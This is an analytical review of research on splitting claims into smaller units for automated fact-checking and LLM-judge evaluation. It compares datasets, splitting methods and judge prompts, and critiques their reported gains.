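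With correct labels, matched evidence raised macro-F1 by 0.063 compared with checking the whole claim. It corrected about two of the model's errors for every new one it introduced. Repeated evidence raised macro-F1 by only 0.023, which wasn't significant. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting improves performance only when each unit has its own evidence.

### Does the gain come from the evidence or the labels?

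The results without labels complicate that conclusion. Repeated evidence, which Akhter and colleagues blame for poor results, scores 0.581, slightly above the score for the whole claim. The matched evidence they recommend scores 0.549, which is below the whole claim's score.

The gain in the main experiment depends on having both matched evidence and correct labels. Replacing repeated evidence with matched evidence raises macro-F1 by 0.040 with correct labels but lowers it by 0.032 without them. Correct labels add 0.078 with matched evidence but only 0.006 with repeated evidence. Akhter and colleagues acknowledge that fine-grained evidence isn't enough without reliable labels. But this makes their main result less useful as a guide to practice, because a system that already had a correct verdict for every unit would have done most of the checking.

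On balanced accuracy, however, both set-ups without labels score slightly above the whole claim. The estimates in the table suggest that the two measures differ because matched evidence without labels made the model stricter, so it rejected more false claims but also many more true ones. About a third of the units are unverified, and many of these have no highlighted sentences. The model may have become stricter because it took a missing excerpt as a sign that the unit is false, whereas the label "unverified" would show that the articles don't settle whether it is true.

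Even the gain with correct labels may not come from splitting. The highlighted sentences are much shorter than the full evidence and contain little irrelevant material, which could also help a model judge an unsplit claim. Giving the model the whole claim with all the highlighted sentences in one list would test this, but the paper has no such set-up. The instructions also varied, since only the whole-claim prompt tells the model not to require perfection and only the unit prompts tell it to weigh the units by importance.

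Even with matched evidence and a correct label for every unit, the model was wrong about roughly a third of the claims, so combining the units must be difficult in itself. For the Germanwings claim, for example, the model has to recognize that the wrong passenger count doesn't make the claim false.

### Repeated evidence on two other datasets

Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence without labels on two other fact-checking datasets. They couldn't test matched evidence there because nobody had marked the evidence for each unit.

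| Dataset | Complex claims | Units | Macro-F1, whole claim | Macro-F1, repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM-Fact (many subjects) | 1,181 | 2,326 | 0.755 | 0.688 |
| COVID-Fact (health) | 163 | 447 | 0.737 | 0.725 |

The drop of 0.067 on MMM-Fact is significant, but the small drop on COVID-Fact isn't. Each MMM-Fact claim has 6 to 10 sources, while each COVID-Fact claim has one, so repeating the evidence lengthens the prompt much more on MMM-Fact. On PHEMEPlus, Akhter and colleagues truncated repeated-evidence prompts at 40,960 tokens. If they did the same on MMM-Fact, some units may have lost part of their evidence.

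Repeating the documents is also an unusual way to supply shared evidence. A system could instead give the model one copy of the documents followed by a list of units. Without a comparison to that setup, it is unclear whether the loss on MMM-Fact comes from the splitting or from the long, repetitive prompt.

### When the unit labels contain mistakes

A real system has to predict the unit labels. Akhter and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label each unit using all the evidence for its claim, then used these labels instead of the correct ones. With matched evidence, macro-F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.596, which is still above the 0.564 for the whole claim. With repeated evidence, it fell from 0.587 to 0.434.

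A wrong label probably does less damage next to a short, relevant excerpt, because the model can easily detect the mismatch. In a long set of articles, it first has to find the relevant sentence. But the published prompts also differ, and only the one for matched evidence includes a warning not to trust the labels blindly. That warning may explain some of the advantage of matched evidence.

Neither result is a good estimate of what a practical system would achieve. The score of 0.596 depends on evidence that people selected by hand. The set-up with repeated evidence doesn't need this manual selection, but its balanced accuracy was 0.441, which is worse than guessing. If the same pattern held in practice, a system without matched evidence would perform better if it gave the model no unit labels.

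These scores are also less certain than the earlier ones. If they cover only the test portion of the data, as the paper seems to indicate, they are based on 39 true and 16 false claims. Judging one more false claim correctly would raise balanced accuracy by about three points.

### Is it better for a labeler to abstain or guess?

Akhter and colleagues also argue that the kind of mistake a model makes matters more than the number of mistakes. They compared Qwen's labels with those of a graph neural network that uses the links between tweets and news articles. The network was much more likely than Qwen to abstain by labelling a unit unverified.

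| Measure | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Units labelled unverified | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| Units labelled false | 24.2% | 5.4% |
| Share of false units found | 31.4% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on true and false units, ignoring abstentions | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Macro-F1 on units | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Macro-F1 on claims, matched evidence | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| Macro-F1 on claims, repeated evidence | 0.434 | 0.442 |

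In the test data, 31.5% of the units are unverified and only 8.7% are false. Qwen labeled units false nearly three times as often as it should have, so most of those labels must have been wrong. Each wrong label gave the model a reason to reject a claim that might be true.

When the labeler abstains by marking a unit "unverified", the model that judges the whole claim can still settle the question. Suppose the source describes Ada Lindqvist as the engineer "behind" the Varrick Bridge, and the labeler can't determine whether this means she designed it. If it abstains, the judging model can use the sentence to reach a verdict. If it wrongly guesses "false", the judging model has to contradict the label to reach the right verdict. This benefit depends on the judging model having the relevant sentence, which is why Akhter and colleagues expect abstention to help most with matched evidence.

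The scores support this argument only indirectly. With matched evidence, the abstaining network's macro-F1 was 0.111 lower than Qwen's on unit labels but only 0.012 lower on claim verdicts, so each of its labeling mistakes seems to have affected the verdicts less. Even this is uncertain, because the network's score on claims had a standard deviation of 0.120 over three runs, and the two labelers also differ in many other ways. A better test would use a single labeler and vary how confident it must be before it labels a unit true or false.

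Abstaining can also leave false units undetected. The test data contains only 21 false units, and the network found fewer than one on average. A cautious labeler may protect the overall verdict, but it won't help a reader find the errors in an answer. The effect of abstaining also depends on the aggregation rule. If every unit must pass, an abstention leads to rejection just as a "false" label does.

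### Better searches for numerical claims

In practice, a system has to find the matched evidence itself, using each unit as a search query. Research on numerical claims tests whether better searches lead to better verdicts. In *QUANTEMP*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 claims from fact-checking organizations, all containing numbers or dates. Each claim is labeled true, false or conflicting, where "conflicting" mostly means that part of the claim is wrong.

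One experiment compared searching with the whole claim against two ways of splitting it. ClaimDecomp turns a claim into yes-or-no questions, and Program-FC turns it into a list of steps to verify. The verifier, a version of RoBERTa-large trained on these claims, always received three text snippets, either the best three for the whole claim or the best one for each of three questions. Splitting therefore didn't increase the amount of evidence.

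ClaimDecomp raised macro-F1 from 52.5 to 57.1, while Program-FC raised it only to 53.4. Splitting helped most with claims that compare quantities, where ClaimDecomp raised the score from 40.7 to 53.6. One such claim was that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. ClaimDecomp's questions led to the correct verdict, "false". Program-FC produced only the fragment "Under GOP plan, U.S. families making $86k", which omits the tax increase, and the verdict was wrong. The verifier also received the questions, so part of the gain may come from them rather than from better evidence.

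QuanTemp++, the 2025 successor to this dataset, excludes evidence published after the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* reports separate scores for the search (NDCG@10) and the verdict (macro-F1).

| Search queries | NDCG@10 | Verdict macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.33 | 55.3 |
| Program-FC | 0.32 | 56.6 |
| ClaimDecomp | 0.34 | 56.5 |
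| Small model trained to imitate the informed queries | 0.33 | 57.3 |
| Informed queries, written using the fact-checker's justification | 0.57 | 58.9 |

The informed queries improved the search score by 73% but the verdict score by only 7%. Splitters that saw only the claim hardly changed the search score, so the gain in retrieval came from the justification rather than from splitting.

### Why better searches may not change the verdict

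The search score probably exaggerates the improvement. To decide which documents were relevant to each claim, the researchers searched the web with the informed queries and kept documents from the results. This gave the same queries an advantage when the researchers tested how well queries found those documents.

The verifier also receives only three snippets, so a search that improves the fourth to tenth results can score higher on NDCG@10 without giving the verifier anything new.

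Evidence has a limited effect on this verifier. It scored 50.7 with no evidence, apparently by using patterns in the wording of the claims, and 59.1 with the documents marked as relevant. Searching with the whole claim brought it to 55.3, and the informed queries brought it to 58.9. Better retrieval therefore improved the verdicts, but there was little room for improvement.

Accuracy was 66.5% with both whole-claim and informed queries, so even that gain didn't mean more correct verdicts. The score for conflicting claims rose from 31.0 to 50.3, probably because the searches found evidence about more parts of each claim, but the score for true claims fell from 53.4 to 45.7. Macro-F1 still rose because it weights the three labels equally.

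A verifier can also misread good evidence. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence confirms the figure, and another reports 3,718 million US dollars, which is roughly the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and answered "conflicting". The researchers call this kind of failure reasoning drift and estimate that it affects about 34% of the claims in QuanTemp. More evidence can make this worse, because the model has more figures to reconcile.

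To reduce these errors, Chungkham and colleagues had a model reason about a claim several times, and a second, trained model chose the most plausible attempt. Using this method only for claims that seemed to need splitting improved performance by 18.8% over a single attempt. The extra work went into interpreting the evidence rather than finding more. This fits the trade-off Hu and colleagues describe, in which extra errors can cancel out the benefit of simpler units.

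Stronger models didn't quickly solve the problem either. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which ten teams checked English claims of this kind. Most teams split the claims before searching, and at least six of the English entries used large language models to reason about the evidence. Only one team beat the best 2024 system, and the difference doesn't seem to be significant. That team had improved both stages, using a newer search model and training a 24-billion-parameter language model to give the verdicts.

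## How small should the units be?

A splitter can cut the same answer into two units or twenty. FActScore's prompt is written to produce the smallest possible facts, while Ramu and colleagues got better citations from larger units. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) argue that no fixed size suits every system, because verifiers differ in how much information they can handle in one statement.

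### Atomicity as a measure of size

Lu and colleagues measure the size of a statement by its atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of nontrivial facts in the statement)

A statement's atomicity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains, so one fact gives 0, two give 1, and four give 2. The bridge sentence contains three facts, so its atomicity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Splitting a statement into two equal halves lowers its atomicity by 1. The scale extends down to −1 for partly trivial fragments, such as "String exists", which comes from splitting "The String is a collection of poetry".

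To compare sizes, the researchers used biographies written by ChatGPT and the search tool PerplexityAI, in which people had already labelled each fact for FActScore. They merged neighbouring facts into pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up to 16 facts per statement. A merged statement counts as true only if all its facts are true, so larger statements are false more often. The mix of true and false statements therefore changes along with the size.

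### Verifiers are most confident at different sizes

Lu and colleagues tested three language models as verifiers. They tested each model in three setups, with retrieved passages, with a few worked examples, and with the statement alone. They measured confidence, the gap between the probabilities that a verifier gives to "true" and "false", so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.8. The table shows where confidence peaked for four of the nine combinations of model and setup.

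| Verifier | Atomicity at the peak | Facts per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 7B with retrieved passages | 1 | 2 |
| T5-3B with retrieved passages | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B with the statement alone | 2 | 4 |

The best size depends on the evidence as well as the model, since Llama 3 8B had different best sizes with different evidence. But size made little difference in some cases. T5-3B's confidence with retrieved passages varied by only about 0.002 across all the sizes.

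High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Lu and colleagues found a strong correlation between confidence and accuracy (0.88), but their results include an exception. On single facts from PerplexityAI, Llama 3 8B had a confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.30 when it received worked examples. With retrieved passages, it was less confident (0.61) and far more accurate (0.80).

### A policy that decides when to stop

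If the best size varies, a system could learn it from the verifier. Lu and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 4.73 million parameters, to decide whether to split each statement further. The language model that does the splitting and the verifier stay unchanged. The process has four steps:

1. The network receives a numerical summary of the current units and decides whether to split the next one.
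2. If it chooses to split, the language model divides the unit into two statements with about the same amount of information.
3. The verifier scores both. The network's reward is their average confidence minus the verifier's confidence in the statement before the split.
4. The new units go to the back of the queue, and the process continues until the network has decided to leave every remaining unit whole.

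Suppose a verifier's confidence in the whole bridge sentence is 0.4. After a split, its confidence is 0.8 for the statement about the opening and length and 0.5 for the one about the designer. The average is 0.65, so the reward is 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25. The reward would be the same if the verifier had wrongly accepted the statement about the designer, because the calculation doesn't compare the verifier's judgments with the correct labels.

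The network learned to split very little when it trained with one verifier, Llama 3 8B judging statements alone. That combination was most confident with four facts at a time. From two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini, the network produced two units that were almost exactly the original sentences. FActScore's prompt produced eight units from the same text, Claim-Split seven and the Russell-based splitter eleven.

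### Did the learned policy improve accuracy?

Lu and colleagues report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy over four prompted splitters. The accuracy gain comes only from PerplexityAI's claims. The table gives the results for both sources, with Llama 3 70B as the splitter and Llama 3 8B as the verifier. "Prompted" is the average of the four prompted splitters.

| Verifier receives | Facts per claim | PerplexityAI, prompted | PerplexityAI, learned | ChatGPT, prompted | ChatGPT, learned |
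|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 2 | 0.501 | 0.753 | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| Worked examples | 2 | 0.248 | 0.347 | 0.626 | 0.609 |
| Claim alone | 2 | 0.277 | 0.437 | 0.596 | 0.512 |
| Retrieved passages | 4 | 0.509 | 0.664 | 0.848 | 0.652 |
| Worked examples | 4 | 0.389 | 0.464 | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| Claim alone | 4 | 0.385 | 0.421 | 0.820 | 0.509 |

The learned policy was more accurate in all six comparisons on PerplexityAI's claims, but less accurate in five of the six on ChatGPT's. The average gain over both sources was only about 0.01. Lu and colleagues describe the ChatGPT results as "only negligible improvements in accuracy" and suggest that ChatGPT's claims are too hard for this verifier.

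A change in strictness could explain both results. The system rejects a claim if any unit fails, so a policy that creates fewer units gives the verifier fewer chances to reject it. This raises accuracy if most claims are true and lowers it if most are false. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, half of the prompted splitters' scores are exactly 0.835, as they would be if the verifier had rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims were false. On a set with that many false claims, a more lenient policy would lower accuracy.

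With DeepSeek-V3 as the splitter, the average gain on PerplexityAI's claims was only about 0.05, and the researchers report no results for ChatGPT's claims. They also don't report how accurate checking is when the claims aren't split. Their only baseline without splitting measures confidence, so the experiment compares ways of splitting but can't show that any of them is more accurate than checking the claims directly.

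### Training the splitter on the verifier's results

The policy controls how often the splitter runs, but it can't improve the units the splitter writes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, published in February 2026, trains the splitter itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model first learns to imitate about 13,700 examples written by the 405-billion-parameter version. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 2,300 labelled claims from Lu and colleagues' data, making eight attempts at each claim.

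Three equally weighted rewards score each attempt. One is for correct formatting. Another comes from a larger language model, which uses a checklist to judge whether each unit makes a single checkable statement, names its subject, keeps necessary details and adds nothing. The third comes from the verifier, MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model:

verifier reward = 1 − (p − label)²

Here p is the geometric mean of the unit scores, and the label is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Suppose the bridge units score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so p is 0.62. The sentence is unsupported, so its label is 0 and the reward is 0.61. If clearer wording lowers the designer unit's score to 0.05, p falls to 0.34 and the reward rises to 0.88. Unlike the confidence reward, this one penalizes a confident mistake, but it requires labelled claims.

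The other parts of the training keep the verifier's feedback from making the units too large. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and used only the formatting and verifier rewards, the average number of units on FELM fell from 5.05 to 3.40. The FELM score fell from 68.57 to 64.94, although the score rose on PerplexityAI's claims, which resemble the training data. The full training scored 67.23 on FELM, slightly below the untrained model with the same prompt.

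### A two-point lead over VeriScore

The trained splitter averaged 71.75 macro-F1 over six test settings, compared with 69.76 for VeriScore's prompt on the same base model and 65.51 for FActScore's. FActScore's prompt produced 22.92 units on average, while the other two methods produced about eight.

| Test setting | Score, VeriScore | Score, trained | Units, VeriScore | Units, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
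| PerplexityAI, single sentences | 71.61 | 73.15 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| PerplexityAI, longer passages | 68.48 | 70.59 | 4.20 | 3.87 |
| ChatGPT, single sentences | 82.76 | 81.74 | 2.85 | 2.41 |
| ChatGPT, longer passages | 75.84 | 78.55 | 5.76 | 4.26 |
| FELM | 67.86 | 67.23 | 6.65 | 5.22 |
| BingChat | 52.02 | 59.21 | 28.00 | 30.73 |
| Average | 69.76 | 71.75 | 8.33 | 8.14 |

One splitter's lead over another that produces nearly the same number of units suggests that the quality of the units matters too. For example, the trained splitter and VeriScore's prompt each split a sentence about Harrison Ford's parents into four units, three of them identical. In the remaining unit, the trained splitter wrote that his mother was a former radio actress named Dorothy, while VeriScore's prompt produced "Harrison Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy". The wrong word led the verifier to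 reject a supported sentence.

The averages are less conclusive than this example. The long BingChat answers dominate the unit counts, and in the other five settings the trained splitter wrote 5% to 26% fewer units. BingChat also accounts for 60% of the lead in the scores. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* takes VeriScore's BingChat and FELM results from a separate experiment by Hu and colleagues.

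The BingChat scores don't seem to be macro-F1 either. Lu and colleagues' method scores 67.60 there but catches only 8% of the unsupported answers, so its macro-F1 could be at most 56. The published scores fit F1 for supported answers alone, and accepting every answer would score about 69 on that measure. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem and gives the trained splitter a similar lead, 71.37 to 69.55, but nearly three quarters of that lead comes from the 115 longer ChatGPT passages.

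A test with ClearCheck, a verifier not used in training, gives better evidence of the units' quality. In four of the six settings, the trained splitter gave higher balanced accuracy than the same base model without training. The splitter therefore seems to have learned something more general than the unit size that works best with MiniCheck.

The experiments don't include a baseline without splitting. Hu and colleagues' test of the same verifier on whole answers is a rough substitute. It gave a balanced accuracy of 56.84 on FELM and 52.23 on BingChat, compared with 56.37 and 55.53 with the trained splitter. The results come from different runs, but they give little reason to think that even a well-trained splitter greatly outperforms direct checking on these answers.

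### Stopping when the grammar is simple

*CREDENCE*, from June 2026, uses grammar to decide when a unit is small enough. After a language model splits a sentence, a parser looks for units that still contain any of these:

- two clauses joined by a conjunction, each with its own subject
- an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because"
- a relative clause with its own subject

A program splits such units further, restores missing names and numbers, and removes near-duplicates. If problems remain, the language model tries once to repair the list. A list that passes every check at the start stays unchanged, which prevents needless splitting.

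The researchers prove that repeated rule-based repairs must eventually stop if the parser makes no mistakes, because each pass removes at least one flagged clause or duplicate. In practice, they run only one pass. On 8,800 examples, second and third passes brought no further improvement.

A grammatically simple sentence can contain more than one fact. "The Varrick Bridge opened in 1931 and is 420 metres long" has an atomicity of 1, but it would pass the conjunction test because both verbs share a subject. In a manual check of 200 outputs, the parser missed about a tenth of the units that needed splitting, mostly because they had no second subject. The prompt also tells the model to split "A because B" into A and B, which removes the causal claim.

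### Results against direct checking

Unlike the other two papers, *CREDENCE* compares accuracy with and without splitting. The same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, further trained as a verifier, checked claims from five fact-checking datasets.

| Dataset | Whole claims | Units from the grammar-based method | FActScore units |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
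| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

FActScore units did worse than the grammar-based units on every dataset, and worse than whole claims on three of the five. On CovidFact, they lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, far more than the grammar-based units raised it. The grammar-based units gained about two points or less on FEVER, PubHealth and CovidFact, and made large gains only on the two datasets where direct checking was close to chance.

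The paper doesn't make clear whether the results in the table come from a majority vote or from the stricter rule that one refuted unit refutes the claim. The stricter rule is probably the intended one, because the APOE4 example works only under that rule. Two of the example's three units are supported, so a majority vote would accept the false claim.

### Why did SciFact gain most?

The researchers say that splitting exposes hidden contradictions, but only about 23 of SciFact's 188 claims join distinct assertions with a conjunction. The 25.8-point gain equals about 48 claims, so even if splitting had corrected the verdict on all 23, more than half of the gain would need another cause.

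Part of the gain comes from the weak baseline. On SciFact, 124 of the claims are false, so a verifier that rejected everything would be right 66% of the time, well above the 54.1% for whole claims. Under the stricter rule, splitting makes rejection more likely, which helps on a dataset with so many false claims. More frequent rejection can't be the only cause, because the 79.9% for split claims is also well above 66%. The rewriting may have made some technical claims easier to match with the evidence, or separate searches may have found better evidence for the units. Testing the same rewritten claims unsplit, against the same evidence, would show how much of the gain depends on unit size.

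## Should a judge split the answer, the reference or neither?

A judge (a language model that gives the support verdict) can split the answer into units or, if a reference answer is available, split the reference and check whether the answer covers each of its facts. Zhang compared these two approaches and a third, splitting neither, in a study first posted in March 2026. In a revised and retitled version, Zhang concludes that the best text to split depends on what the support label measures.

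### Precision and completeness

A "supported" label can require factual precision alone, or completeness as well. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls completeness factual recall and uses a separate list of facts for each measure. In its simplest form, factual recall is:

recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all facts in the reference

Suppose that, according to the reference, the Varrick Bridge opened in 1931, replaced a ferry, is 420 metres long and carries two lanes. An answer that gives only the year and the length has a precision of 2/2 = 1 and a recall of 2/4 = 0.5. A judge that lists the answer's claims finds two supported claims and passes the answer. Listing the reference's facts instead would show that the ferry and the lanes are missing.

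That judge has the opposite weakness. If the answer covers all four facts but adds the unsupported claim that Ada Lindqvist designed the bridge, every item on the reference's list passes, and the judge doesn't check the added claim because it isn't on the list.

### Four prompts for the same judge

In Zhang's experiment, the judge receives a question, a reference and an answer, and returns one of three labels in a single call: supported, partially supported or unsupported. The four prompts are similar in detail:

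- Split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Follow a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting anything.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both texts and make both checks.

A program built the test cases from three datasets, with 200 questions from each and two answers per question. The supported answer is always a word-for-word copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, the other answer is false and labeled "unsupported". For ASQA, whose questions have several readings, the other answer covers only the first half of the readings. For QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers, it contains only the first half of the list. These half answers are labeled "partially supported", even if everything in them is correct.

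The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on one case from each dataset, with the texts shortened.

| Reference | Answer | Splitting the answer | Rubric | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the Sydney Harbour Bridge began on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. | It officially began on 28 July 1923. | supported | partially supported | partially supported |
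| Saipa made the Shahin, Tiba, Saina, Quick and 151. | Shahin, Tiba | supported | partially supported | partially supported |
| The side of the road you drive on depends on the country. | You have to drive on the right. | unsupported | partially supported | unsupported |

Splitting the answer caught the false statement but missed both omissions, and the rubric did the reverse. Splitting the reference gave the intended label in all three cases.

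### Which prompt was most accurate?

On ASQA, Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 0.778 when it split the answer, 0.850 with the rubric and 0.975 when it split the reference. Every judge recognized at least 94% of the word-for-word copies, so accuracy differs between prompts mainly on the other half of the cases. The next table shows accuracy on that half alone. Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only two of the prompts.

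| Dataset and judge | Split answer | Rubric | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 95.0% | 89.0% | – | – |
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
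| ASQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |
| ASQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | – | – |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 86.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| QAMPARI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| QAMPARI, Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 99.0% | – | – |

On TruthfulQA, every judge was at least as accurate when splitting the answer as when using the rubric, and two were significantly more accurate. On ASQA, three of the four judges missed most of the omissions when they split the answer. GPT-4.1 caught 16% of them by splitting the answer and 87% by splitting the reference.

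A survey of evaluation rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites Zhang's study as evidence that fine-grained splitting makes omissions harder to detect. In the revised results, that conclusion holds only for splitting the answer, because splitting the reference detected omissions best on ASQA.

On ASQA, splitting both texts caught 15 to 26 percentage points fewer omissions than splitting the reference alone, even though it should in theory combine the strengths of the two checks. The judge still had a list of what was missing, but it may have given that list less weight when it also had a list of the answer's claims, all of which were supported.

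Splitting the answer also used more tokens than the rubric on the two datasets where it was less accurate. On ASQA, it used an average of 77 more tokens per call with Opus 4.6 and 65 more with GPT-4.1. On QAMPARI, it used 293 more with Opus 4.6 and 256 more with GPT-4.1, because the judge has to write out long lists of answers and repeat each supported claim in a second list. On TruthfulQA, it used slightly fewer tokens than the rubric, 28 fewer with Opus 4.6 and 8 fewer with GPT-4.1. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA and raised overall accuracy by 12.5 to 21.3 points. On QAMPARI, it used 63% to 69% more tokens and barely improved accuracy, since the judge already caught nearly every omission with the rubric.

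### Wording, output format and length

The rubric includes an instruction to consider completeness, but the main prompt for splitting the answer doesn't. That difference alone could explain the rubric's lead on ASQA. Zhang therefore wrote two more versions of each prompt and tested them on 50 ASQA cases. With Opus 4.6, all three versions of the splitting prompt scored 0.78, including one that mentions completeness, while the rubrics scored 0.88 to 0.94. But the version that mentions completeness only has the judge list and check the answer's claims, and its output format has no field for missing facts. A better test would have the judge split the answer and then identify what the reference adds.

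Another control kept the rubric but had the judge report its findings in the splitting prompt's output format, with instructions not to split the answer.

| Prompt (50 ASQA cases) | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rubric with the splitting prompt's output format | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Split the answer | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Zhang concludes that the gap persists in this control, because the reformatted rubric still scores below the original one. But in the table, changing the format alone removed most of the rubric's lead. Filling in fields for claims may draw the judge's attention to what the answer contains, even without an instruction to split it. With 50 cases, the drop is only four or five answers, so this possibility needs a larger test.

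Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.76 when it split the answer and at 0.86 to 0.88 with the rubric, whether its output was limited to 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The lower figure for splitting therefore wasn't caused by too little output space.

Zhang also swapped each reference for one from another question. This changed 34% to 50% of the verdicts on ASQA but at most 5% on TruthfulQA, although an unrelated reference shouldn't support either answer. The judges may have recognized TruthfulQA's common misconceptions and relied on their own knowledge, in which case its scores partly measure truth rather than faithfulness. They still used the reference to some extent, since removing it lowered their accuracy to between 0.55 and 0.75.

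### Is an incomplete answer a wrong answer?

The ASQA results depend on counting a correct but incomplete answer as only partially supported. Zhang labeled 60 of the cases by hand, including ten of these incomplete ASQA answers, and judged nine of the ten fully supported. Zhang agreed with the program's label on all the other cases. One of the nine answers gives 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. That is correct and answers the question, but the reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress.

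Using the hand-made labels reverses the ranking of the prompts. The table shows the number of correct verdicts out of 60.

| Judge | Program's labels: split answer | Rubric | Split reference | Zhang's labels: split answer | Rubric | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53 | 55 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 48 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 52 |

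Splitting the answer and using the rubric differ by only one or two cases, and one person made the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. Still, the reversal shows that the best prompt for catching omissions does worst if the omissions don't matter.

Other human raters have been more lenient than a model about incomplete answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grades for GPT-4o's answers about legislation with human grades. In 10.8% of cases, the model rejected an answer that people had accepted, for example because it was consistent with the law but not specific enough. The reverse happened in only 0.9% of cases.

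*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Splitting an incomplete reference more carefully wouldn't fix that.

### Answers written by a model

Copies and half copies of a reference are easier to judge than ordinary answers, which use different words and add details. For a more realistic test, Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answer 50 ASQA questions each. Zhang counted the full answers as supported and the first third of each as partially supported.

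| Judge | Split answer | Rubric | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.5% | 61.5% | 56.0% |

With all three judges, the rubric still beat splitting the answer, but splitting the reference no longer had a clear lead. It labeled only 19% to 36% of the full answers as supported and marked most of the others as incomplete. Splitting the answer also rejected many full answers, perhaps because they included details that weren't in the reference.

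However, these labels are unreliable. A fluent full answer may omit part of the reference, so some of the apparent false alarms could be correct. The program also failed to shorten 25 of the 100 answers. It cut answers only at a full stop followed by a space, and these had none, so the "partial" version was the full answer with an extra full stop. The same text then had two different labels, so no judge could get both right.

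### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests the same mechanism in a larger study of longer texts, the notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. It compares 293 notes that each lack one fact from the transcript, and 202 that each contain one added or altered fact, with correct versions of the same notes. The main measure is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note below the correct one, where chance is 0.5.

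Eight judges that read the whole note scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A judge that reads a whole text may therefore still miss what it leaves out, even though Zhang's rubric caught omissions better than splitting the answer did. Similarly, in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the best model judge on one set of medical answers separated complete from incomplete ones with an AUC of 0.56, barely above chance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

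Fox and colleagues then had models list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, which corresponds to splitting the reference. The last two columns show how often each method flagged a single note without being given its correct version.

| Method | Score on omissions | Score on added or altered facts | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
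| Best of the eight whole-note judges | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple list of about 62 facts | 0.809 | 0.712 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Filtered list, facts graded by importance | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call that lists and checks facts, with room to reason | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two lists improved the omission score but lowered the score on added or altered facts, as expected from the bridge example. These methods still beat chance on those errors, perhaps because altering a fact can make the original look missing.

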